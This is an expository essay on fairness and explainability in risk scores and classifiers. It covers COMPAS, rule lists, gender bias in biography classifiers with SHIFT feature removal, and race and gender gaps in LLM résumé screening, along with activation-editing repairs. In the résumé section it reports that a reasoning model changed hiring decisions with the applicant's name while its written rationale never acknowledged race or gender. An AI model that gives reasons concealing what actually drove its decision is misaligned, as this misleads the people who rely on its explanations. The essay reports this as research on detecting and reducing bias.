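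ProPublica sorted people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants, and both fall in the middle band. On the reconstructed curve, that six-year gap corresponds to 6 × 0.056, or about 0.34 points. A regression that uses these bands treats 27 and 33 as the same age, so some of this difference may appear as an effect of race.

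Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the score and trained several models to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race helped very little; with boosted trees, it reduced the typical error from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

That conclusion is less well supported than their criticism of the regression. Groups can differ modestly but consistently even when the gain in average accuracy is small. Criminal history also explained surprisingly little of the remaining score, and the researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and drug use, which are the most likely to act as proxies for race. Neither ProPublica nor its critics had established whether race drove the scores, and Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only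 the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

They also argued that the failure of the regression undermined the error counts, because ProPublica had implied, by adjusting for age and criminal history, that a score based only on those would be fair. This argument goes too far, since the accuracy of the 45% and 23% rates as counts does not depend on what produced them, and a person may object to the difference even if age explains all of it.

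Access to the formula would have helped a great deal here. According to *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), Northpointe replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description and that every agency using the scores already had full access to their logic. Defendants did not have that access. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required reports containing a COMPAS score to warn that the company kept the weights secret. By 2020, the company was trying to publish its model under a patent.

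Secrecy also made it harder to correct individual mistakes. Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal records who had the lowest possible score for violence, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges. They suspected errors in the data but couldn't confirm them. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, found an error on his COMPAS form after a parole board denied him parole, but he couldn't show that it had affected his score. Somebody with access to the software could have checked this with a counterfactual test, by correcting the entry and running the calculation again.

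### A rule list as accurate as COMPAS

Some of the secrecy was hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built a program called CORELS that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With the penalty they used, 0.005, a rule has to correct at least one prediction in 200 to earn its place. The program also proves that no other list it could have built from the same conditions does better on the training data. On ProPublica's data it produced this list:

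1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

Across ten test sets, lists like this one were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%. The difference is well within the variation between test sets. This supports Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions rarely need a black box. It doesn't show that COMPAS works the same way as the lists, because two very different formulas can be equally accurate.

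Angelino and colleagues also gave the program conditions that included race, but none of the best lists used them. Yet the list's error rates for black and white defendants were almost as unequal as those of COMPAS. Black defendants in the data were younger and averaged 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants, so more of them met the list's conditions. Rudin and colleagues found a similar pattern with an even simpler rule, which predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for black defendants.

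A model that anyone can memorise can therefore still fail ProPublica's standard, so interpretability does not guarantee fairness in that sense. The list does let people debate more specific questions, such as whether a court should hold a 19-year-old's age against him or whether four old arrests should outweigh everything else. They can also calculate how each change to the list would affect the error rates.

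### Why a zero for race proves little

CORELS ignored race, so a feature attribution would correctly give race a score of zero, as it did for ethnicity in the loan formula. A simple risk score makes it possible to see where the difference between groups goes:

score = 1 + 0.5 × (prior arrests) + 0 × (race)

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and that people in A have an average of four prior arrests and people in B an average of two. The overall average is three. A typical member of A scores 3 and a typical member of B scores 2. Calculated as for the loan formula, their attributions are:

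- typical member of A: arrests 0.5 × (4 − 3) = +0.5, race 0
- typical member of B: arrests 0.5 × (2 − 3) = −0.5, race 0

If the court detains everyone who scores 3 or more, it holds the first person and releases the second. In one town, the people in A may have committed twice as many offences. In another, both groups may have committed offences at the same rate, while police patrolled A's streets more heavily and caught twice as many offenders. The attributions are the same in both towns. Whether the score is fair depends on how the arrests came about, and the model contains no information about that.

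Attributions can be more useful when people compare them between groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test that trains a second model to predict a person's group from the attributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the groups are getting their scores for different reasons. In the example it would do so easily, because the arrests attribution is usually positive in group A and negative in group B.

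This test can also detect differences that don't show up in outcome counts. Suppose the formula also adds 0.25 × (house moves), and that members of A have moved once on average and members of B five times. The average score is now 3.25 in both groups, so comparing averages shows no difference. But the attributions for arrests are still +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, while those for house moves are −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B. The formula penalises A for arrests and B for house moves, and the two effects cancel out. However, the test would also flag a legitimate input if it differed between the groups, so someone still has to decide whether the difference is justified.

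Standard tools do little to prompt such comparisons. *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson, 2021) examined four explanation tools, including LIME, on models trained with the COMPAS data. All four identified influential inputs, but none had a feature for examining the effect of attributes that the user marked as sensitive. The researchers warned that someone reading the weights of a logistic regression could easily overlook proxies. They checked only which features each tool had, not how well people detected bias with them. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) points out that explanations can also be manipulated to make an unfair model look fair.

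### How explanations changed people's judgments

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested how ordinary people judge fairness when they see an explanation. They trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data with race as one of the inputs, and a second version on data they had processed to reduce racial bias. The processing cut the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036 without reducing accuracy. They then recruited 160 people online and assigned each of them to one version of the model and one of four styles of explanation:

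- **Influence:** how strongly each input counts in the model as a whole.
- **Demographic:** what share of people in each category, such as each age band, had the predicted outcome in the training data.
- **Sensitivity:** which changes to this defendant's details would have reversed the prediction.
- **Case-based:** how many similar defendants in the training data had the predicted outcome.

Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. In two of the six, the original model's prediction would have changed if the defendant had been of the other race.

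Participants rated the original model less fair than the processed one and gave lower ratings to predictions that depended on race. Sensitivity and case-based explanations, which concern one defendant, made the difference between predictions clearer than the two styles that describe the whole model did. Sensitivity explanations had the largest effect on ratings of the original model, which makes sense because they are counterfactual tests in words and stated that a different race would have changed the result.

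The effect depended on what people already believed. About a third of participants thought that using race to predict crime was fair or had no strong view, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. The effect specific to sensitivity explanations was statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for these views. People who already trusted machine learning gave higher fairness ratings when they saw an explanation of the whole model. The same explanation could therefore reassure some people and alarm others, even though the model had not changed.

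One participant who saw the influence explanation of the processed model called the model fair because "it doesn't discriminate by race, but rather on age and prior convictions". The participant inferred this from the zero attribution for race, overlooking that age and convictions differed by race in these data. Dodge and colleagues asked for ratings, which may not predict whether people would follow a biased recommendation. Every participant also saw an explanation, so the experiment compares styles of explanation and can't show whether people would have judged the predictions better or worse without one.

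## Predicting occupations from biographies

Dodge and colleagues asked people how fair a model's predictions were, but did not ask them to make any decisions. A later experiment gave explanations to people making decisions, using a model that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. Other researchers used the same biographies to try to remove gender bias from inside a language model, with explanations meant for people who could change the model.

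In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected the biographies from a public archive of web pages. They searched for text that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and found 397,340 biographies covering 28 occupations. They hid the first sentence of each and trained models to predict the occupation from the rest, much as a recruiter might when searching the web for candidates.

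For each occupation, they measured the share of men and the share of women whom a model labelled correctly. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest model, which registers only which words appear, recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Among the surgeons it recognised, the share of women was therefore

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 11.6%

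A recruiter who relied on the model would reach a group with an even smaller share of women than the profession itself. Across occupations, the models tended to do worse on whichever gender was in the minority.

As with COMPAS, counting outcomes was enough to find the disparity. To see how much of it came from openly gendered words, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she". In this counterfactual test, the simplest model's prediction changed for 5.5% of biographies. Deleting the gendered words before training narrowed the gaps and left accuracy about the same, but large gaps remained for some occupations. Even after the deletions, a neural network correctly predicted a person's gender 68.2% of the time in a test set that was half women, because other words acted as proxies.

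### Highlighted words and people's decisions

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited 600 people online and asked each of them to decide whether 14 biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Each biography came with a recommendation from a model, and participants earned a small bonus for every correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

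- **No explanation:** participants saw only the biography and the recommendation.
- **Task-relevant words:** they also saw highlights from a model that used words such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd".
- **Gendered words:** the highlights came from a model that used the words most predictive of gender. These included pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering".

LIME produced the highlights. The researchers chose logistic regression for both models so that the highlights would accurately reflect how the models worked. They also picked biographies on which the two models agreed, so participants in every condition received the same recommendations. Eight of these were right, and the six wrong ones all followed a stereotype, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

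| | No explanation | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness of the model (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gender gap in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | wider | 9.7 points |

Participants rated the model one point less fair when they saw gendered highlights, even though its recommendations were identical. The lower ratings therefore could not reflect a difference in how often the model was wrong or whom its errors affected. A person can still reasonably object to a model that uses the word "husband", whatever its results.

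People who rated the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who rated it fairest overrode 31%. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, Gallaga reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the model when they saw gendered highlights than when they saw task-relevant ones.

Overriding more recommendations did not lead to better decisions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and as people's fairness ratings fell, they overrode more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones.

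It is harder to say whether the decisions became fairer. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the men. Gendered highlights halved this gap, which would normally count as an improvement in group fairness. But the gap can shrink without people getting better at spotting mistakes. Suppose that 100 women professors and 100 women teachers all receive the recommendation "teacher", and 100 men in each occupation all receive "professor". If people override 40% of the recommendations at random, they will mistake 60 of the women professors for teachers and 40 of the men, a gap of 20 points. If they override 50%, which is equivalent to tossing a coin, both numbers become 50 and the gap disappears, although half of all the decisions are wrong in both cases.

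Sharing errors more evenly may still benefit some people, particularly women professors whom recruiters would otherwise overlook. But organisations usually leave the final decision to a person because they expect that person to catch the model's mistakes, and the highlights did not help people do so.

The task-relevant highlights were more worrying because they made participants more willing to accept stereotyped recommendations, which widened the gender gap. The highlighted words looked unobjectionable, but the model that used them made the same stereotyped errors as the other model. An attribution of zero to a defendant's race could give the same false reassurance.

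The participants were not recruiters, and the researchers left out biographies that were too easy to classify. Each participant also saw only one kind of highlight, whereas a real model would probably mix them. The effects could easily be larger or smaller in practice.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest telling decision-makers about a system's group fairness instead of showing them which words it used. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a related idea on parole decisions, using explanations designed to highlight racial bias in the AI's recommendations. It reports less biased decisions, but the explanations did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily.

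### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used explanations to change the model itself. They built a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier could label these biographies perfectly by learning to recognise gender, profession or a mixture of the two.

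They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. The usual remedy would be to train it on labelled examples of male nurses and female professors. Marks and colleagues wanted a method for developers who have no such examples, and called it SHIFT. It works as follows:

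1. Use sparse autoencoders, trained beforehand on general text, to break the language model's activations into features.
2. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's correct answers on the training data, and keep the features with the largest effects.
3. Have a person inspect each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
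5. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still at zero.

The effect in the second step is

effect = −log C₀(y|x) + log C(y|x)

where C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer y for biography x, and C₀(y|x) is the same probability with the feature set to zero. If removing a feature lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, its effect is about 0.41. Running this test separately for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from how sensitive the output was to small changes in each one.

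This left 67 features. For each, the researchers looked at the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. One feature responded to words about women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. Another responded to "RN" (registered nurse) and "nurse", so they kept it. They removed 55 of the 67 features.

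| Method | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Profession correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
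| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would score 50% in the gender column. The concept bottleneck represents each biography only by its similarity to 20 job-related words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". With retraining, SHIFT almost matched the classifier trained on balanced data, even though SHIFT used no balanced data.

Interpretable features were important to this result. Marks and colleagues also tried inspecting individual neurons, but gave up because they could not tell which ones to remove. One neuron, for example, seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences and to words containing capital letters or numbers. Even when they used the balanced data to choose the neurons, removing them worked much less well than removing features.

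The features could distinguish gender from profession because the autoencoders had learned those features from other text. In the training biographies, gender and profession always coincide, as "doctor" and "man" did in Lee and colleagues' translation example. General text mentions many women who are not nurses, so it is possible to tell whether a feature responds to gender or to profession.

### What the reviewer had to know

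The reviewer needed to know roughly what nurses and professors do, and that gender should not affect the answer. Marks and colleagues say that nobody has to know the unwanted signal in advance. This is right in principle, since the reviewer can ask whether each feature has anything to do with the job. But the researchers created the bias themselves and also reviewed the features, so the experiment does not show how often someone unaware of the bias would have found it.

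Gender is fairly easy to recognise in a list of words. A feature for women's health would be harder to judge, because it is relevant to nursing and probably more common in women's biographies.

Marks and colleagues did not compare SHIFT with deleting names and pronouns from the biographies, a simpler fix that De-Arteaga and colleagues had tried. That fix requires no access to the model's internals, but someone must first suspect that the model uses gender. Methods that erase gender as a direction in the activations usually need labelled examples in which gender and profession do not coincide.

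### Decision-makers and developers

Deck and colleagues distinguish between using explanations to observe how fair a system is and using them to change it. In both experiments, explanations showed that a model relied on gendered information. Schoeffer and colleagues' participants could respond only by accepting or reversing one prediction at a time, and they could not work out whether a particular woman was a teacher from the fact that the model had used the word "she". Marks and colleagues could remove the model's reliance on gender for every biography at once, then measure the result for all four groups.

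This probably accounts for much of the difference in results, but the experiments differed in other ways too. Professors are easier to tell apart from nurses than from teachers, and the people who inspected the features were experts in the method. Marks and colleagues also did not include a group that tried to repair the classifier without seeing the features, so the benefit of the explanation itself is less certain than that of the whole procedure.

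### Larger models and unstable features

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied SHIFT to two larger language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. Without retraining, accuracy on profession rose only a little, from 69.6% to 72.8% on the smaller model and from 70.8% to 77.1% on the larger. With retraining, accuracy reached 94.2% and 96.0%. The classifiers no longer relied much on gender, with or without retraining. It seems that removing the features dealt with the bias, and that the classifiers needed retraining to make good use of the remaining features.

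SHIFT's advantage over simpler methods also shrank. On the larger model, the concept bottleneck got 94.7% of professions right and did slightly better than retrained SHIFT for the worst-off group, at 91.5% compared with 90.3%. Yin and colleagues' version of SHIFT finds the features in 107 seconds on that model instead of 908, but a person still has to inspect them.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the need for human judgment. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns SHIFT into an automated test of how good an autoencoder is:

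score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this formula, Marks and colleagues' result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) chooses which features to remove using balanced data, and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a small classifier trained to detect gender. Both methods are useful for comparing autoencoders, but they require someone to have already identified gender as the problem and labelled it, which SHIFT was meant to make unnecessary.

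A more basic difficulty is that the features an autoencoder learns depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random numbers they started from. In one example, with about 131,000 features from the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% appeared in different runs. Autoencoders with the type of penalty that Marks and colleagues used were more stable than a newer type. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

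Two reviewers could remove different sets of features and both eliminate the classifier's reliance on gender, so a repair does not necessarily need a unique list of features. But one reviewer's autoencoder might separate gender from nursing while the other's combines them in a single feature, and the second reviewer would then have to either leave the bias in place or damage the classifier. Some of the gender information may also lie outside the features, since Marks and colleagues' autoencoders failed to reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations.

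Lee and colleagues raise a related concern about the text used to train the autoencoder. If gender and profession are strongly correlated in that text, a feature that seems to link them may behave differently where the correlation no longer holds, and removing that feature may not correct the bias.

Marks and colleagues could check their repair because they had kept a balanced test set. A developer without one would find it much harder to notice a failed repair. They could partly check by swapping the pronouns in some unlabelled biographies, since the repaired classifier should give the same answer before and after the swap.

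## Language models that screen job applicants

Marks and colleagues deliberately introduced the gender bias that they removed from their biography classifier, but language models that screen job applicants can acquire unintended biases. Large recruitment platforms already use such models. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) measured how several models treated identical applications, then tried to remove the bias by editing the models' activations.

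### The same résumé under different names

Researchers took 111 real résumés from people in information technology and varied the name and pronouns on each to suggest a Black or white man or woman. A model read one version at a time and decided whether to interview the applicant. Any gap in interview rates had to come from the name and pronouns or from chance.

They tested leading commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tested four open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and edit: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3.

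Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another warned it not to favour or disfavour historically disadvantaged groups, a third told it to check for hidden assumptions, and the longest was several paragraphs about fair hiring.

These instructions seemed to work in a simple prompt, as earlier researchers had found, and most gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include. They named a company, gave its location and pasted in text about its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

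With Meta's culture text in the prompt, the race gap for Mistral rose from 2 to almost 12 percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. For the three commercial models, it was between 6 and 9 points. Every substantial gap favoured Black over white candidates or women over men. The gaps stayed about as large when the researchers deleted the passages in Meta's text that mention the value of varied backgrounds, which suggests that those passages don't explain the direction.

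When few applicants get interviews, a gap of a few percentage points can mean a large difference in their chances. In one of the "top 10%" tests, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of the women and 6.3% of the men, so a woman was twice as likely to be accepted as a man with the same résumé.

Removing names would not have solved the problem. In another test, Karvonen and Marks left the résumés anonymous and added one line about membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. All four open-weight models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, by up to 7.6 points. A college also suggests prestige and region, so this test alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

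### Reasons that left out race and gender

Some prompts asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. With Meta's text, this reduced the race gap from 6.6 to 3.9 points for GPT-4o and from 8.4 points to almost nothing for Gemini. When the researchers added the "top 10%" instruction, the gaps grew again, to 4.6 points for GPT-4o and 7.4 points for Gemini.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for mentions of race or gender, had GPT-4o review it as well, and found none. They then examined a version of Claude 4 Sonnet that its developer had trained to reason before answering. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the name changed, and its reasoning contained no acknowledgment of this.

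One of those résumés described a long career in military computing. When it carried the name Tamika Williams, the model's answer described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it listed a lack of experience at modern technology companies as a reason to reject him. A recruiter would have found either answer plausible on its own, much like the word "leadership" in Lipton's example of the admissions officers, and would have needed both answers to see the problem.

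Written reasoning is sometimes more informative than this. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same collection of résumés and again found gaps of about three to five points in favour of women and Black candidates. But they had to exclude many combinations of model and trait because the model had openly discussed the trait, if only to dismiss it. They counted a bias as unstated when the reasoning cited the trait in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed.

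Their method also weakens the argument, raised earlier with the asthma rule and the word "Posting", that explanations are needed because a counterfactual test works only if somebody already suspects the right thing. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 of the applications and propose traits that might matter. They then had the applications rewritten to add or remove each trait, and compared the decisions. In hiring, this showed that one model preferred Spanish speakers, a bias the earlier study had not looked for. The search did not require access to the model's internals, but it can find only traits that the first language model proposes.

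### When the direction changes

Other studies suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the model and the task. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications, with a distinctively white name on one application and a distinctively Black name on the other. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. The prompts named the employer but did not describe its culture, which may be one reason the gaps were smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found.

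In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) traced the preference to post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and meet human expectations. They compared ten models with their versions from before this stage and found that post-training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large. Across all the post-trained models in the study, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates were 8% more likely to be selected than white ones, but disabled candidates were 6% less likely to be selected than others. The study diagnosed the source of an error, in this case the training stage responsible, by comparing outputs alone.

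A model can also favour different groups at different steps of hiring. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Every model's average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. Besides the names, the wording also differed, with words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. Where the researchers could detect a separate effect of the name, title and pronouns, it made up between a third and three fifths of the gap.

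*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that job adverts with assertive, "agentic" wording lowered the scores that six open-weight models gave to women. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tests 18 models on résumés without names, in which hobbies and languages still hinted at gender and ethnicity. Résumés suggesting Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those suggesting Malay or Indian women, and asking the models for a rationale did not reliably reduce the bias. An employer therefore cannot assume that a bias found elsewhere, or its direction, will hold for its own prompts.

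### Moving activations to a midpoint

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the open-weight models from using race and gender at all. Their method, affine concept editing, treats each of these as a direction in the activations. For race, it works as follows at each layer:

1. Run the model on short decision scenarios about white people and about Black people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
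2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation σ, so that activations that always vary widely do not dominate. Rescale the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
3. Measure how far along u each group's average lies, and take the midpoint, b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
4. Whenever the model runs, move each activation v along u until it reaches the midpoint.

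The last step uses the formula

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the position of v along the direction. The researchers did the same for gender and subtracted both corrections, at every layer and for every word or part of a word in the prompt.

Suppose a layer has two activations, with averages of (4, 9) for the white group and (1, 1) for the Black group. The difference is (3, 8). If the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the scaled difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the white group's average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 9 = 9.6 and the Black group's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the midpoint b is 5.5.

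If one résumé produces the activations (5, 5) under a white name and (2, 1) under a Black name, their positions along u are 7 and 2.

- White name: (5, 5) − 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.1, 3.8)
- Black name: (2, 1) + 3.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.1, 3.8)

The activations are now identical, so later layers cannot treat the two versions differently.

The example works perfectly because the two versions differed only along u. The edit leaves any other difference in place. Even the group averages still differ, at (1.54, 5.72) and (3.46, 4.28), because the scaling in the second step turned u slightly away from the line between them. *Representation Surgery* (2024) derives edits that make the groups' averages, or both their averages and their spread, match exactly.

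Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint because a simpler edit, which sets every activation's component along u to zero, badly damaged the Gemma-3 models. In the example, the simpler edit would turn (5, 5) into (0.8, −0.6), which is further from anything the model normally computes.

### Who got an interview after the repair

The remaining gaps, averaged over the four instructions, were usually under one percentage point and always below 2.5. This held for Meta's text, for General Motors' text with the "top 10%" instruction, and for the college test. The race direction came from scenarios that didn't involve colleges, so its success in the college test is fairly good evidence that the models had been inferring race.

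The table gives average interview rates with Meta's text, calculated from the researchers' results for each instruction. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | −3.71 |
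| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | −0.48 |

The gaps closed in different ways. Mistral's interview rate for Black candidates fell by almost 13 percentage points, while its rate for white candidates barely changed. Gemma-3 12B's rates rose for both groups. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in overall interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain Gemma-3 12B's results, because removing a preference for one group gives no reason for the rates of both to rise.

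Nobody had judged which of the 111 applicants deserved an interview, so the experiment cannot show whether the repaired models chose better or worse candidates. MMLU is a weak substitute, because a model could score well on it and still have become poor at judging résumés.

Some gaps under individual instructions were also larger than the averages. With one instruction, the repaired Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points, and with another it favoured men by 3.2. These gaps largely cancel out in the average, but an employer would use only one prompt. Chance may account for some of the 5.4-point gap, which is a difference of 12 decisions, with 222 decisions made for each gender.

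### Whether the repair would work elsewhere

An earlier repair of this kind had not transferred well. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied two small models that made college admissions and hiring decisions. They searched for the part of the activations that carried race and replaced it with its average over four racial groups. In one of the models, Gemma 2B, this cut their measure of bias by 57% for admissions and 37% for hiring.

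The researchers then presented the admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of sentences and applied the same edit. The measured bias fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but the share of applicants admitted also fell, from 41% to 4%. A model that rejects almost everyone has little room to treat groups differently, so a repair needs checking against overall acceptance rates as well as gaps between groups.

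Karvonen and Marks designed their test with this failure in mind, taking the directions from short synthetic scenarios and applying them to long, real résumés. In the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, the edit changed overall interview rates by at most 1.8 points. The test provides much better evidence of transfer than Nguyen and Tan had, but all the résumés came from one field, the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and the only comparisons were between Black and white candidates and between men and women. The edit also never had to correct a bias in favour of men or white candidates in these tests, though the formula should work in either direction because it moves both groups to the same point.

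The repair also requires access to the model's activations. An employer that uses GPT-4o or Claude through the developer's service can run the paired test, but only the developer can edit the activations. Karvonen and Marks compared their edit with instructions in the prompt but not with further training, so it is unclear whether editing activations works better than retraining the model.

A different objection is that the repair assumes a fair decision ignores race and gender, and a paired test measures whether it does. Equal treatment of identical résumés does not produce equal interview rates if one group has had fewer chances to build a strong résumé. Someone who thinks employers should compensate for this might not regard the original gaps as a fault. Gao and colleagues take the opposite view, that a systematic preference in either direction fails a basic requirement of equal treatment.

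Disability is a harder case for the assumption. Wang and colleagues, who found the penalty for disabled candidates, point out that US disability law calls for reasonable accommodation, not just identical treatment. Suppose an applicant explains that a two-year gap in employment was due to illness. A model edited to ignore disability might count the gap against the applicant like any other, when a fair reader would consider the reason.

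### Bias inside models with equal outputs

Karvonen and Marks found the bias by changing names and comparing decisions, and they needed the activations only to remove it. They chose race and gender in advance and calculated the directions from labelled examples, whereas the reviewers in the biography study read each feature before removing it. Removing the bias this way is a practical benefit of white-box methods (those that read or change a model's internals), but it involved less human understanding than the word "interpretability" suggests, because nobody had to understand how the models reached their decisions.

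A model's internals might also reveal a bias that its outputs do not. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed a direction for expertise by comparing activations on sentences from self-described experts and novices. In a version of the same hiring task, pushing the model Gemma-2-9B away from expertise cut its hiring rate from 78% to 53%, so the direction affected decisions. Applicants' positions along the direction differed by race and gender even where hiring rates did not differ detectably.

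Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found something similar in mortgage decisions. Gemma-3 12B approved matched applications at equal rates whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant, yet its activations differed between the two. By multiplying the average difference by between 5 and 40 and adding it to the middle layers, the researchers could reverse nearly all decisions of certain kinds. Because they magnified the difference, the experiment shows more about what someone tampering with the model could achieve than about what happens to ordinary applicants. They could not trace the difference to particular features with a sparse autoencoder.

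A hidden difference of this kind is a reason to test a model in more situations, since the models that Karvonen and Marks studied also seemed fair until the prompt mentioned a real company. Such a difference would be more useful if it predicted which models will become biased. To test this, Karvonen and Marks used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most influenced decisions in the simple prompts. Models with more race and gender features among these tended to show larger gaps later, but the researchers had few models to compare and many ways to run the analysis. Their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

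## People predicting a model's apartment prices

Predicting a model's behaviour should be easier when the whole model is a formula that fits on a screen. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, using a model that estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side. The experiments measured how well people could predict the model's output on a new input (simulatability), whether they followed the model when that would help them, and whether they noticed when it was badly wrong.

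### One model, presented four ways

The simpler version of the model had two inputs:

price = $350,000 × (bathrooms) + $1,000 × (square feet) − $260,000

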